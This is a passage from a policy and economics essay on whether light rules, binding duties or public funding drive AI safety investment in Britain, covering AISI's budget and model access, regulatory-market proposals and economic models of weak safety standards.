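Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, who were researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, make both claims. They argue that three problems discourage companies from investing in assurance technology. Companies do not know what future rules will require, so they cannot set research priorities. They do not know which tools developers and other buyers will find most useful. Demand for some tools is also so weak today that the research might never pay for itself. Clear rules would solve the first problem and perhaps part of the second, but fixing weak demand would require a mandate or some other source of customers.

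Their main proposal combines the two. The government would publish a three-year roadmap towards mandatory standards on risk assessment, safety and security, limited to significant risks such as those to critical national infrastructure. They compare the likely effect to that of emissions standards, which they credit with large-scale investment in British climate technology. They also argue that a duty to report is not enough, because a rule that only made companies report their emissions would not have produced the same innovation. They made this criticism of the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, but it applies equally to California's frontier AI law, which also relies on disclosure.

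Other proposals in the paper would create demand without a law, so a government could adopt them while keeping its regulation as light as it is now. The paper proposes £50 million for prizes and milestone payments, which the government would pay only when a company solved a set problem. A suggested £10 million prize would reward methods that let an auditor confirm facts about a model without seeing confidential data. The paper also proposes writing higher safety standards into public contracts and spending £10 million of AISI's budget on seed grants.

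The paper's best-known figure is a forecast by the investment firm Juniper Ventures that the world market for assurance technology will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The market would have to more than double every year for seven years. The broad definition of assurance technology includes techniques for aligning models, security hardware and tools for labelling AI-generated content, so some of the total is work that developers would do on their own products anyway. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways add that British companies could earn almost $24 billion a year by 2030 if they won the same 8.5% share that Britain had of the cyber security market in 2022. Both figures are based on what one investor hoped for in 2024, and neither separates the spending that laws would cause from the rest.

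The paper also describes how Britain could profit from the EU's rules. Article 39 of the AI Act allows for assessment bodies outside the EU, and if the EU recognised British ones, they could assess high-risk systems for the European market. Providers would then pay for safety work in Britain to comply with European law. The opportunity may be small, though, because most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own systems.

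### A duty to buy regulation

Clark and Hadfield propose creating the demand deliberately. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then at the University of Toronto. Their "regulatory markets" would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. The government does not prescribe methods.
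2. Private organisations, with or without a profit motive, develop methods of achieving the outcomes and apply for a licence to act as regulators. They have to show that their methods work and that they are independent of the companies they will regulate.
3. The government obliges AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. A company can choose its regulator and switch to another, but it cannot go without one.
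4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and monitors them. The government may also authorise it to collect fines.
5. The government audits the private regulators, and suspends or revokes the licence of any whose methods fail to achieve the outcomes.

In principle the private regulators compete on cost and efficiency and not on leniency, because all of them must reach the same outcomes.

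The paper uses commercial drones as an example. An attacker can alter an image in a way that people don't notice but that makes an AI model misread it; in one demonstration, a model mistook an altered picture of a panda for a gibbon. The government would limit how often such attacks on drones could succeed. A private regulator might keep a secret collection of attacks to test its clients' models, and help the clients train their models to resist them. That training is expensive and can make a drone worse at its ordinary job, so a regulator would have a commercial reason to invest in safety research, since finding a cheaper or less damaging method would win it clients.

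Clark and Hadfield want private money because public budgets are smaller. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. They also hope that safety engineers will leave AI companies to found regulators, and suggest that OpenAI's safety team could become one. That would add to the world's safety work only if OpenAI hired replacements.

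The proposal suits some kinds of safety investment better than others. Many companies sell hiring software, so they could support several competing regulators. Only a few companies train frontier models, and Clark and Hadfield accept that two or three clients could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators.

A regulatory market would be both binding and principles-based, since the only precise duty on an AI company is to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. That regulator writes the specific requirements and can revise them without waiting for a legislature. Under the proposal, an industry consortium could start such a market voluntarily and later hand its oversight to a public agency. The White House Accord resembles the first step, since the companies have agreed to hire auditors and develop standards together, but it does not commit them to handing oversight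 to a public agency.

### Proposals in the British Parliament

In November 2023 Lord Holmes, a Conservative, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* in the House of Lords. It would put the five principles of the British government's white paper into law and add others, including that businesses should test AI "thoroughly and transparently". It would also create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and accredit independent auditors. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to let those auditors examine its processes and systems.

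The bill would require the AI Authority to "have regard to" the principles, but the principles would not bind companies directly. Companies would not have to allow audits until a minister had made regulations, and the bill leaves open how often audits would happen and who would pay for them. The bill could therefore create a large market for third-party assurance or almost none.

Holmes's argument about investment rests mainly on clarity. In his February 2026 paper, *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, he complains of a decade without clarity or consistency for innovators and investors, and says that companies follow voluntary principles partially or not at all. He told the Lords in March 2024 that "right-size regulation" "drives innovation and inward investment", according to IAPP's *Proposed UK AI regulation bill receives second reading in House of Lords*. He was talking about investment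 in general, and his paper doesn't estimate its size. But his bill shows that a government can give principles legal force without replacing them with a detailed rulebook.

The first bill got as far as its third reading in the Lords in May 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* by the parliamentary tracker Westminster Brief. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and Westminster Brief lists nothing after the formal first reading.

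A committee of MPs has since gone further on frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. no definition of harms and acceptable levels of risk
2. no statutory power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release
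5. no evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that a developer cannot reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee praises AISI but warns that, under voluntary cooperation, AISI may not see a model before release, and a developer may not act when AISI's assessment differs from its own. The MPs want a strategy that may need to include targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

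Some of these changes would create paid work for engineers. Developers would need evaluators to verify their claims and produce evidence before release, and security staff to contain models during training. Defining acceptable risk would itself cost little, but without a definition, testers who measure a model's abilities can't say whether it has failed. Powers to see or stop a model would mainly strengthen public testers, who would then need larger budgets.

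The committee also believes that Britain could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance. It doesn't estimate what those exports would be worth, and the £38 billion a year in the same paragraph refers to AI's possible effect on the whole economy. The MPs rely on an April 2026 session, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), at which the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall said, "We could lead in the AI assurance industry." The strengths she named were AISI and a new measurement centre at the National Physical Laboratory, both of which the government funded without passing an AI statute, so her opinion supports public spending at least as much as binding duties.

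### Box-ticking

A company has little reason to want a difficult test if it buys one only because the law requires it. Clark and Hadfield give the example of car makers that designed vehicles to detect emissions tests and adjust their performance to pass.

They also discuss credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will not repay. American agencies first sold ratings to investors, who wanted them to be accurate. From the 1930s, regulators wrote ratings into the rules on what banks could buy, and in the 1970s the agencies began to charge borrowers instead, many of whom needed a good rating to sell their debt. The energy company Enron had high ratings until just before its bankruptcy in 2001, and in 2008 the agencies abruptly cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top grade to junk. Regulation had given the agencies dependable customers without making their ratings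 reliable.

Clark and Hadfield blame poor supervision. The US financial regulator recognised certain rating agencies in 1973 without overseeing them, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating their methods. They conclude that a government must supervise the organisations that do the checking and be able to remove a bad one. They are probably right, but one study they cite suggests that this would be difficult. After errors damaged Standard & Poor's reputation, the agency recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. If AI companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor could win business in the same way.

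Oversight weakens when the supervisor lacks staff, as it did in US aviation. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do part of the safety certification of its aircraft, including the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Before the crashes, government investigators had found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work at manufacturers, reviewed the work of only nine in a year. The AI Act's internal assessments carry a similar risk.

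Medical devices are a more hopeful example. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private organisation, and officials observe some audits to check the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth does not prove that manufacturers spent more on safety, because many may have joined to replace several national audits with one. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge the results. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools and the EU's audits of large online platforms are closer to AI.

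### Small companies and immature tests

Binding duties can also favour large companies, which spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Frontier Economics' estimates work out at about £33,900 per high-risk product for a small firm with two products, and £28,300 for a large firm with ten. The difference per product is modest, but the small firm has far less revenue to cover the cost.

Legislators can exempt small companies, as California does for the main duties in its frontier AI law. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways would instead limit mandatory standards to significant risks, and under Holmes's bill, burdens should be proportionate to benefits. Exempting low-risk systems seems better for safety than exempting small companies, because a small company can make a dangerous product. However, small makers of high-risk systems would get no relief.

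Large firms may come to dominate the market for checks as well. The United States had ten recognised credit rating agencies when Clark and Hadfield wrote, but two had most of the business. In England and Wales, a 2007 law allowed several bodies to regulate lawyers under a common supervisor, which is close to a regulatory market. It produced little competition because each regulator covers a professional title, so a solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have to qualify for another profession. Clark and Hadfield propose capping each regulator's market share and making switching easy.

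The objection about immature methods is harder to answer. When an MP asked Hall how to decide which AI systems to allow into the world, she replied that "we do not know yet" and called the field "an evolving science". Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways acknowledge that the British government's safety standards for frontier AI were not ready to become law in 2024, although they thought the standards were far more detailed than the AI Act. If a law names a particular test too early, companies will pay for that test and investors will have less reason to fund a better one. Researchers have repeatedly shown how published defences against altered images can fail, so a law that prescribed one could have obliged companies to buy something that did not work.

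Clark and Hadfield propose putting outcomes in the law and leaving the methods open. This works well for drones or cars, because a government can count successful attacks or accidents. It works less well for a frontier model that might one day help someone make a biological weapon. Such events are too rare to yield a useful accident rate, so the regulator has to rely on tests of what the model can do, and researchers are still developing those tests. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways recommend reviewing the standards regularly, which would help, but each change also makes the rules less predictable for investors.

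### The risk of losing access

British ministers have a further objection, about frontier evaluation. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI, including independent verification by experts who might work inside the laboratories. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, told Burnham that the principles echoed that report. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He said that Britain might lose access to the models if it imposed such a duty, and that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American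 models if a new regulator were created.

If they are right, a law meant to increase testing could reduce the testing Britain already does. Byrne replies that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in the country. EU law supports his argument, because it already requires frontier developers to evaluate their models and they still sell there. But the EU is a much larger market, so developers would lose more by leaving it. The objection has little force against duties on hiring tools or medical software, whose makers do not supply AISI with frontier models.

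In October the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). This power could make AISI's access more secure, but it would not by itself oblige any company to hire an auditor.

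## The case that public money, talent and access to laboratories matter more than rules

AISI, Britain's best-known AI safety institution, owes little to regulation, whether light or strict. It exists because ministers decided to fund it, and it can test unreleased models because developers agree to share them. People who see this as the general pattern think safety work happens where there are already skilled engineers, frontier developers and government budgets, and that a country's AI rules have little effect on where it happens.

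Testing an unreleased model for its ability to break into computer networks takes engineers who understand both language models and hacking. Such people are scarce, and many live near the companies and universities that trained them. They also need access to the model, preferably with its safeguards switched off, which only the developer can provide. Someone also has to pay for the work, although most of the benefit goes to people who will never buy the test. Requiring the test by law cannot quickly increase the number of people able to do it, so the same few teams may do the work whatever the rules are.

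This argument is stronger on where safety work happens than on how much gets done, because a government that hires from a developer's safety team may only be moving engineers from one employer to another.

### AISI's money and staff

In April 2023, a month after publishing its white paper on AI regulation, the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most capable models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

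The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its budget as £66 million a year on a page of its website that was still online in June 2026. In its annual report that July, AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), allotted the institute £240 million from the ministry's research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That averages £60 million a year, about 9% less than the website's figure before adjusting for inflation.

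On 24 October, the government announced £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The money may overlap with the earlier £240 million. AISI will have an average of about £90 million a year if all of it is new and covers the same four years, or £60 million if none of it is new. Either way, AISI receives a small part of public science spending, as £240 million is about 0.4% of DSIT's research budget for the period.

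AISI has more than 100 technical staff and by July 2026 had tested over 30 advanced models. Its budget also pays for outside research, and it has priority access to Britain's public supercomputing programme, which is worth more than £1.5 billion. A private start-up would struggle to match that computing power, whatever rules it worked under.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute recruited these people while paying less than the private sector. In discussing this success, it cites a Civil Service Commission article on urgent and specialist recruitment, which suggests that AISI did not rely only on the government's ordinary hiring process. Its senior staff have included former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, for example, led OpenAI's governance team before becoming AISI's chief technology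 officer, and became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, described its experts as "drawn from around the world" in *Our 2025 year in review*.

Engineers who accept lower pay to work at AISI presumably do so for other reasons, most likely early access to unreleased models and a chance to influence governments. If AISI lost that access, it could eventually lose staff as well as the chance to test those models.

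Money alone does not bring researchers quickly. DSIT's £54 million Global Talent Fund, which helps 12 universities and research institutions recruit from abroad, had attracted eight leading researchers by the end of May 2026. However, the fund was still new then, and it covers all of science.

### Grants, software and neighbours

AISI also funds outside safety research, and reports more than £15 million in grants. One £5 million programme, the Challenge Fund, offered up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as misuse and human oversight of autonomous systems, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The programme would fund 25 projects at the maximum grant. Such a grant may determine whether a university group can employ a safety researcher, and it involves no regulation.

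Its most widely used product is probably Inspect, free software for testing models. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that runs the model on them and may give it tools such as a web browser, and a "scorer" that grades the results. Evaluators can run the same test on models from different companies without rebuilding it each time. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it could significantly lower costs for new assurance firms and give British ones an advantage, because local engineers already know it. The argument about costs is convincing, but the advantage for Britain is less certain, since foreign firms can download the same software.

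The number of organisations AISI has attracted is less clear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an "organic ecosystem" around the institute and the Bletchley summit, which they credit with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. But those figures cover the whole British AI assurance market, and the government published them in November 2024, when AISI was a year old, so AISI cannot have created most of those jobs.

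The organisations they name as examples are also older than AISI. The data science company Faculty dates from 2014 and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, from 2018. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, launched in May 2023, a few weeks after ministers announced the taskforce. AISI may have given all three more work and helped persuade them to stay, but it did not create them. Their founding dates suggest that AISI grew in London partly because the people were already there.

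Public money for AI in general can easily be mistaken for public money for AI safety. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what ministers were doing for start-ups in AI safety and governance. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, began with the Sovereign AI Unit's budget of up to £500 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026). The unit aims to turn promising AI companies into "national AI champions", and safety companies are only one kind of candidate. The government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund is entirely for assurance but is much smaller, at £11 million.

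DSIT's own measures would not show whether its spending brings in private safety investment. Its annual report measures the goal of "technology you can trust", which includes AISI, only by the share of adults who have recently seen potentially harmful content online.

### Does AISI support the case for light rules?

Supporters of light-touch regulation can fairly say that Britain built AISI, one of the world's leading testing bodies, without an AI statute. They can add that AISI's lack of regulatory powers may help it, because developers might share less with an inspector who could fine them. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI "is very well respected by developers" and that this "is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

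But public money, not light regulation, pays AISI's engineers. The government estimated in 2023 that British businesses would spend £107.4 million over ten years following advisory principles. AISI's £240 million is more than twice that and covers only four years. The two sums are in different years' prices, but inflation does not come close to explaining the gap. If the estimate is roughly right, taxpayers will fund far more safety work under the British approach than companies will fund because of the principles.

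Many countries have no general AI law, but few of them have an institute as well funded as Britain's AISI. Ministers could also have created AISI alongside a strict statute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that similar institutes now exist in ten other countries, including France, where the AI Act applies, and Japan, which has much lighter rules. Britain helped to set up many of them, so imitation explains part of the spread. Still, governments under very different laws have made the same kind of investment, as one would expect if the decision to spend mattered more than the rules.

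AISI also shows that safety work can grow in a country where companies train few frontier models. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, and that its copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at CMS, told Breese that Narayan had overstated the law, since developers may train on licensed material and those who train without a licence usually risk being sued rather than prosecuted. High energy costs and copyright claims still deter companies from training models in Britain, but they did not stop AISI from hiring people to test models trained elsewhere.

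AISI needs the goodwill of companies in another country for that work, and in September 2026 it found that it also needed their government's.

### Seventeen days without access

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added, "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy".

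The White House had tried something similar in June, when the same office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI by the time the request became public. It had released the model only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, while OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The September models were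 already on sale when the story broke, so AISI had apparently lost the chance to test them before release.

The administration dropped its request in October, as The Telegraph reported on the 11th and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported the next day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report to The Telegraph's. The actual interruption for AISI was longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report appeared. The reversal allowed developers to share their models with AISI but did not require them to.

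The minister's explanation in June was incomplete. AISI lost access because a third party objected, even though its reputation with developers had not collapsed in three months. Developers with valuable relationships in Washington have good reason to accept a White House request even if it has no legal force, and more money for AISI would not have changed that.

A British statute would not have fully solved the problem either. The Commons committee's proposed power to obtain access might have covered Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, which their makers were selling widely. It would have been much less effective for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. A country can require testing before a model enters its market, but that gives it little leverage over a developer that is not trying to enter.

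A public institute can survive an interruption of this kind. AISI's staff could study safeguards, improve Inspect or test released models while they waited, and the Treasury kept paying them. A commercial evaluator that charged by the test would have lost revenue, and a small one might have had to lay off staff. An investor deciding whether to fund such a company in London now has to consider that an American official might cut off its supply of models. That risk seems a more serious obstacle to private frontier testing in Britain than anything in the five principles.

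Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it set testing requirements for AI in critical national infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service, UKAS, certify firms that can meet them. The government would then have a list of approved suppliers to hire. This could create paying customers for British assurance firms without a general AI law, though much of the money would still be public.

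### The American and European bodies

AISI's American counterpart has had less money and better access. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has been part of the Commerce Department's standards agency throughout. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 budget, well below what Britain was spending on AISI.

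Like AISI, the US testing body relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain had spent more on testing and had built the software that American evaluators use, but the September request would still have put American testers ahead of AISI for every new model from OpenAI and Anthropic, because the US government is the developers' home government.

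Money, talent and access to laboratories do not always go together, which complicates the claim that they matter more than rules. In September, Britain had the money and the people, but the United States controlled access. A government without frontier developers of its own can provide money and talent and still have to ask for access.

Unlike AISI, the EU AI Office has legal powers over developers. The European Commission set it up in early 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers and policy officials as well as people able to test models, so that number is not comparable with AISI's 100 or more technical staff.

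The AI Office also buys expertise from outside. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks from general-purpose models, including biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI. The total is only about an eighth of AISI's average yearly budget, but the spending followed from the law. The Commission needs these assessments to supervise developers under the Act, so the contracts are an example of derived demand with a public body as the customer.

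The contractors don't have to do the work in the EU. If an existing team in London or Berkeley wins a contract, binding duties would have increased total investment in safety engineering, as their supporters argue, but the work would be done where the talent already is, as those who stress talent argue.

The American episode shows a limit to the AI Office's legal powers. They are most useful once a developer sells a model in the EU, and a developer can delay that by launching first in the United States. If the White House asked a company to withhold information that the AI Office had demanded, the company would have to choose between refusing an informal request from its own government and risking a European fine. In September, AISI could not counter such a request with the threat of a fine.

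### What the order of events can show

The three explanations of safety investment predict different sequences of events. If light rules attract investment, safety teams and assurance firms should arrive after a government commits to such rules, and in larger numbers than in stricter countries with similar talent. If binding duties attract it, firms should appear and hire as a law approaches, and demand should weaken when legislators postpone the law. If money, talent and access matter most, growth should follow budgets, new laboratories and testing agreements, and changes to the rules should have little effect.

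The British dates only partly support the last explanation. Google DeepMind, Faculty and the Centre for the Governance of AI were all working in the country before the March 2023 white paper, so it cannot have attracted them. But the taskforce and its large budget followed only a month later, so we cannot tell from the dates whether the light rules or the money influenced a company that opened a London office the following year. The AI Office fits the case for binding duties better, since the Commission created it to enforce the Act.

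A law can also influence investment before it is enacted, so the date of enactment can mislead. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than three years before it became law, and an entrepreneur who founded an auditing company in 2022 may have been preparing for it. To judge whether the Act played a part, it would help to know what the entrepreneur told investors at the time and whether the first customers were preparing for the Act or had other reasons to buy.

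Sudden changes are more informative than founding dates. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties in July 2026 changed the rules while laboratories and engineers stayed where they were. If assurance firms that serve European customers then cut jobs or lost funding while similar firms elsewhere did not, the duties had been sustaining demand. If their hiring hardly changed, their customers probably had other reasons to buy. The White House's request in September removed access to models while Britain's rules stayed the same. If an evaluator then moved staff to the United States, or chose California over London for its next office, that would be evidence that access matters more than either country's regulation.

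## What economic models predict about weak rules and safety spending

Economic models can show what would have to be true for a weak rule to raise or lower safety spending, but they cannot replace empirical evidence. Two recent models give different results. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a low minimum standard for companies that adapt AI models can make their products less safe than no standard would. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that such a standard has no effect.

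In both papers a weak rule is a low standard that every company obeys. A demanding standard that regulators rarely enforce is also light-touch regulation, but neither paper covers it.

### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer and colleagues describe two companies that work one after the other. A developer, G, trains a general-purpose model and brings it to a safety level β₀. A specialist, D, adapts the model for one use, such as medical screening, and brings it to a final safety level β₁. Customers pay rβ₁ for the product, where r is the revenue per unit of safety. The developer receives a share δ of that revenue, between 0 and 1, and the specialist keeps the rest. They agree on δ before either invests.

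Each company's costs rise faster and faster as it supplies more safety. The developer pays c₀β₀² and the specialist pays c₁(β₁ − β₀)², where c₀ and c₁ are numbers for how expensive safety work is for each of them. Their profits, U_G and U_D, are therefore:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Before any of this happens, a regulator announces a minimum θ_G for the developer's model and a minimum θ_D for the finished product. A minimum of zero means there is no rule. Either company can pull out if it expects a loss, in which case there is no product and both earn nothing.

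Without rules, the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁ units of safety, the point beyond which another unit would cost more than it earns. It adds this amount whatever the developer did earlier, so if the developer does one unit less, the finished product is one unit less safe and both companies lose revenue. The developer therefore has a reason to invest in safety, and it does so up to δr/2c₀.

Suppose c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Each company then adds 0.25 to safety, for a final level of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875. Now the regulator sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only, slightly below what the two companies already achieve.

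1. The developer considers doing no safety work. The specialist would then have to supply all 0.49 itself, at a cost of 0.49², or 0.2401.
2. The specialist's half of the revenue would be 0.245. It would still make a tiny profit, so it would stay in business and comply.
3. The developer would also receive 0.245, at no cost. That is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing.
4. The developer therefore stops investing, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

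Before the rule, the developer could not cut safety spending without making the product worse. The rule requires the specialist to make up the shortfall, but only up to the required minimum.

In this example, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, most of all just above 0.375, where safety drops by about a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety. The range that lowers safety is narrower when the developer has a smaller share of the revenue. At a 20% share, it runs from 0.45 to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every revenue split in which both companies get something, some weak rule lowers safety.

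The same rule nearly doubles spending on safety, from 0.125 to 0.240, even though the product becomes less safe. One company doing all the safety work spends much more than two companies sharing it, because each company's costs rise with the square of the work it does. An official who judged the rule by safety spending would therefore mistake it for a success.

Spending can also fall. In the paper's own version of this example, the companies learn of the rule and then choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer's share rises to almost 88%, and the specialist only breaks even. Each company adds 0.245 to safety, which again falls to 0.49, and total spending falls slightly, to 0.120.

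### Minimums for both companies

A higher minimum for the specialist raises safety, but a pair of minimums can achieve the same level of safety at lower cost. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example with an equal split.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Total safety spending | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
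| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.240 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.223 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If only the specialist has to reach a safety level of 1, the developer does just enough to keep the specialist from pulling out, and takes all the profit. If both companies have to meet minimums, safety is twice what it would be with no rule, and both companies earn more.

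The two companies could not reach this outcome by agreement. Suppose they promised each other to add 0.5 each. Once the developer had added its 0.5, the specialist could add only 0.25 and raise its profit from 0.25 to about 0.31, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer expects this, so it never invests the 0.5. A legal minimum makes the specialist's promise credible, so Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device". They suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. They also prove that, for any split that gives both companies something, setting both minimums above the unregulated levels by a small enough amount leaves both companies better off.

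They also solved 49,686 versions of a richer model in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Rules again backfired when they were slightly weaker than existing practice and fell mainly on the specialist. In further examples, where work on either performance or safety affected the cost of the other, a rule that applied only to the specialist led the developer to invest only in performance and leave safety to the specialist. If that happened in practice, the developers' own safety teams would shrink first.

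### Britain's rules mostly reach users

In Britain, medical device makers and banks have to meet standards when they use AI, but no rule sets a minimum safety level that developers must meet for the underlying models. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended this reliance on sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

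The UK government accepted in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024) that existing rules often apply to the companies deploying AI, which may be badly placed to find or fix a model's flaws. It gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. The tool discriminates because a foreign developer trained the underlying model on biased employment data, but a rejected candidate would probably have a claim only against the firm.

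Even so, the conditions for backfiring are probably uncommon in Britain. The five principles set no minimum, so they give developers no assurance that someone else will do the safety work. A binding sector standard would backfire only if it were slightly lower than what companies would achieve anyway, and if the developer cared enough about sales in that sector to change its behaviour. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies. A company that sells one model worldwide is unlikely to cut its safety training because British hospital suppliers have to do more. It would have a stronger reason if many large countries regulated only the users of AI. At present, backfiring is most likely with a small British developer that sells to a single regulated industry.

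Smith reported that in October the government proposed a power to inspect and test AI companies. This power would apply directly to developers, but inspection alone does not set a minimum, so θ_G would still be zero in the model.

The EU is due to have rules for both developers and specialists. Only the rules for developers apply for now, because the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems. In the table, a minimum for the developer alone raises safety from 0.50 to 0.65, since the specialist adds as much as before. The postponement may therefore have reduced specialists' safety work in the EU, but there is no evidence in this model that it gave developers a reason to do less.

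### A model with competing firms

In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to m competing firms. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies with customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider loses nothing directly.

The provider first trains the model for safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm can then do further safety training of its own before deciding how much to sell.

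Tsoy measures safety work in training examples. The provider's level is n, where n = 1 means no extra training, and each extra example costs the provider λ_p, for a total of λ_p(n − 1). A firm adds k examples at λ each. The provider's examples are less relevant to any particular business, so they count only as n^ρ, where 0 < ρ < 1. The safety level of a firm's product is then k + n^ρ.

Accidents add b/(k + n^ρ)^β to the cost of each unit that a firm sells. Here b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them (it has nothing to do with β₀ and β₁ in the other model). Every example costs the same, but each prevents fewer accidents than the one before. A firm stops when its product reaches the safety level

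k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its unit costs. The firm's own training is whatever the provider has left undone:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The provider invests because a safer model saves the firms money, and it recovers part of that saving through higher fees. Its bargaining power φ, between 0 and 1, determines how large a part. If firms pay a flat subscription on top of running costs, the provider chooses

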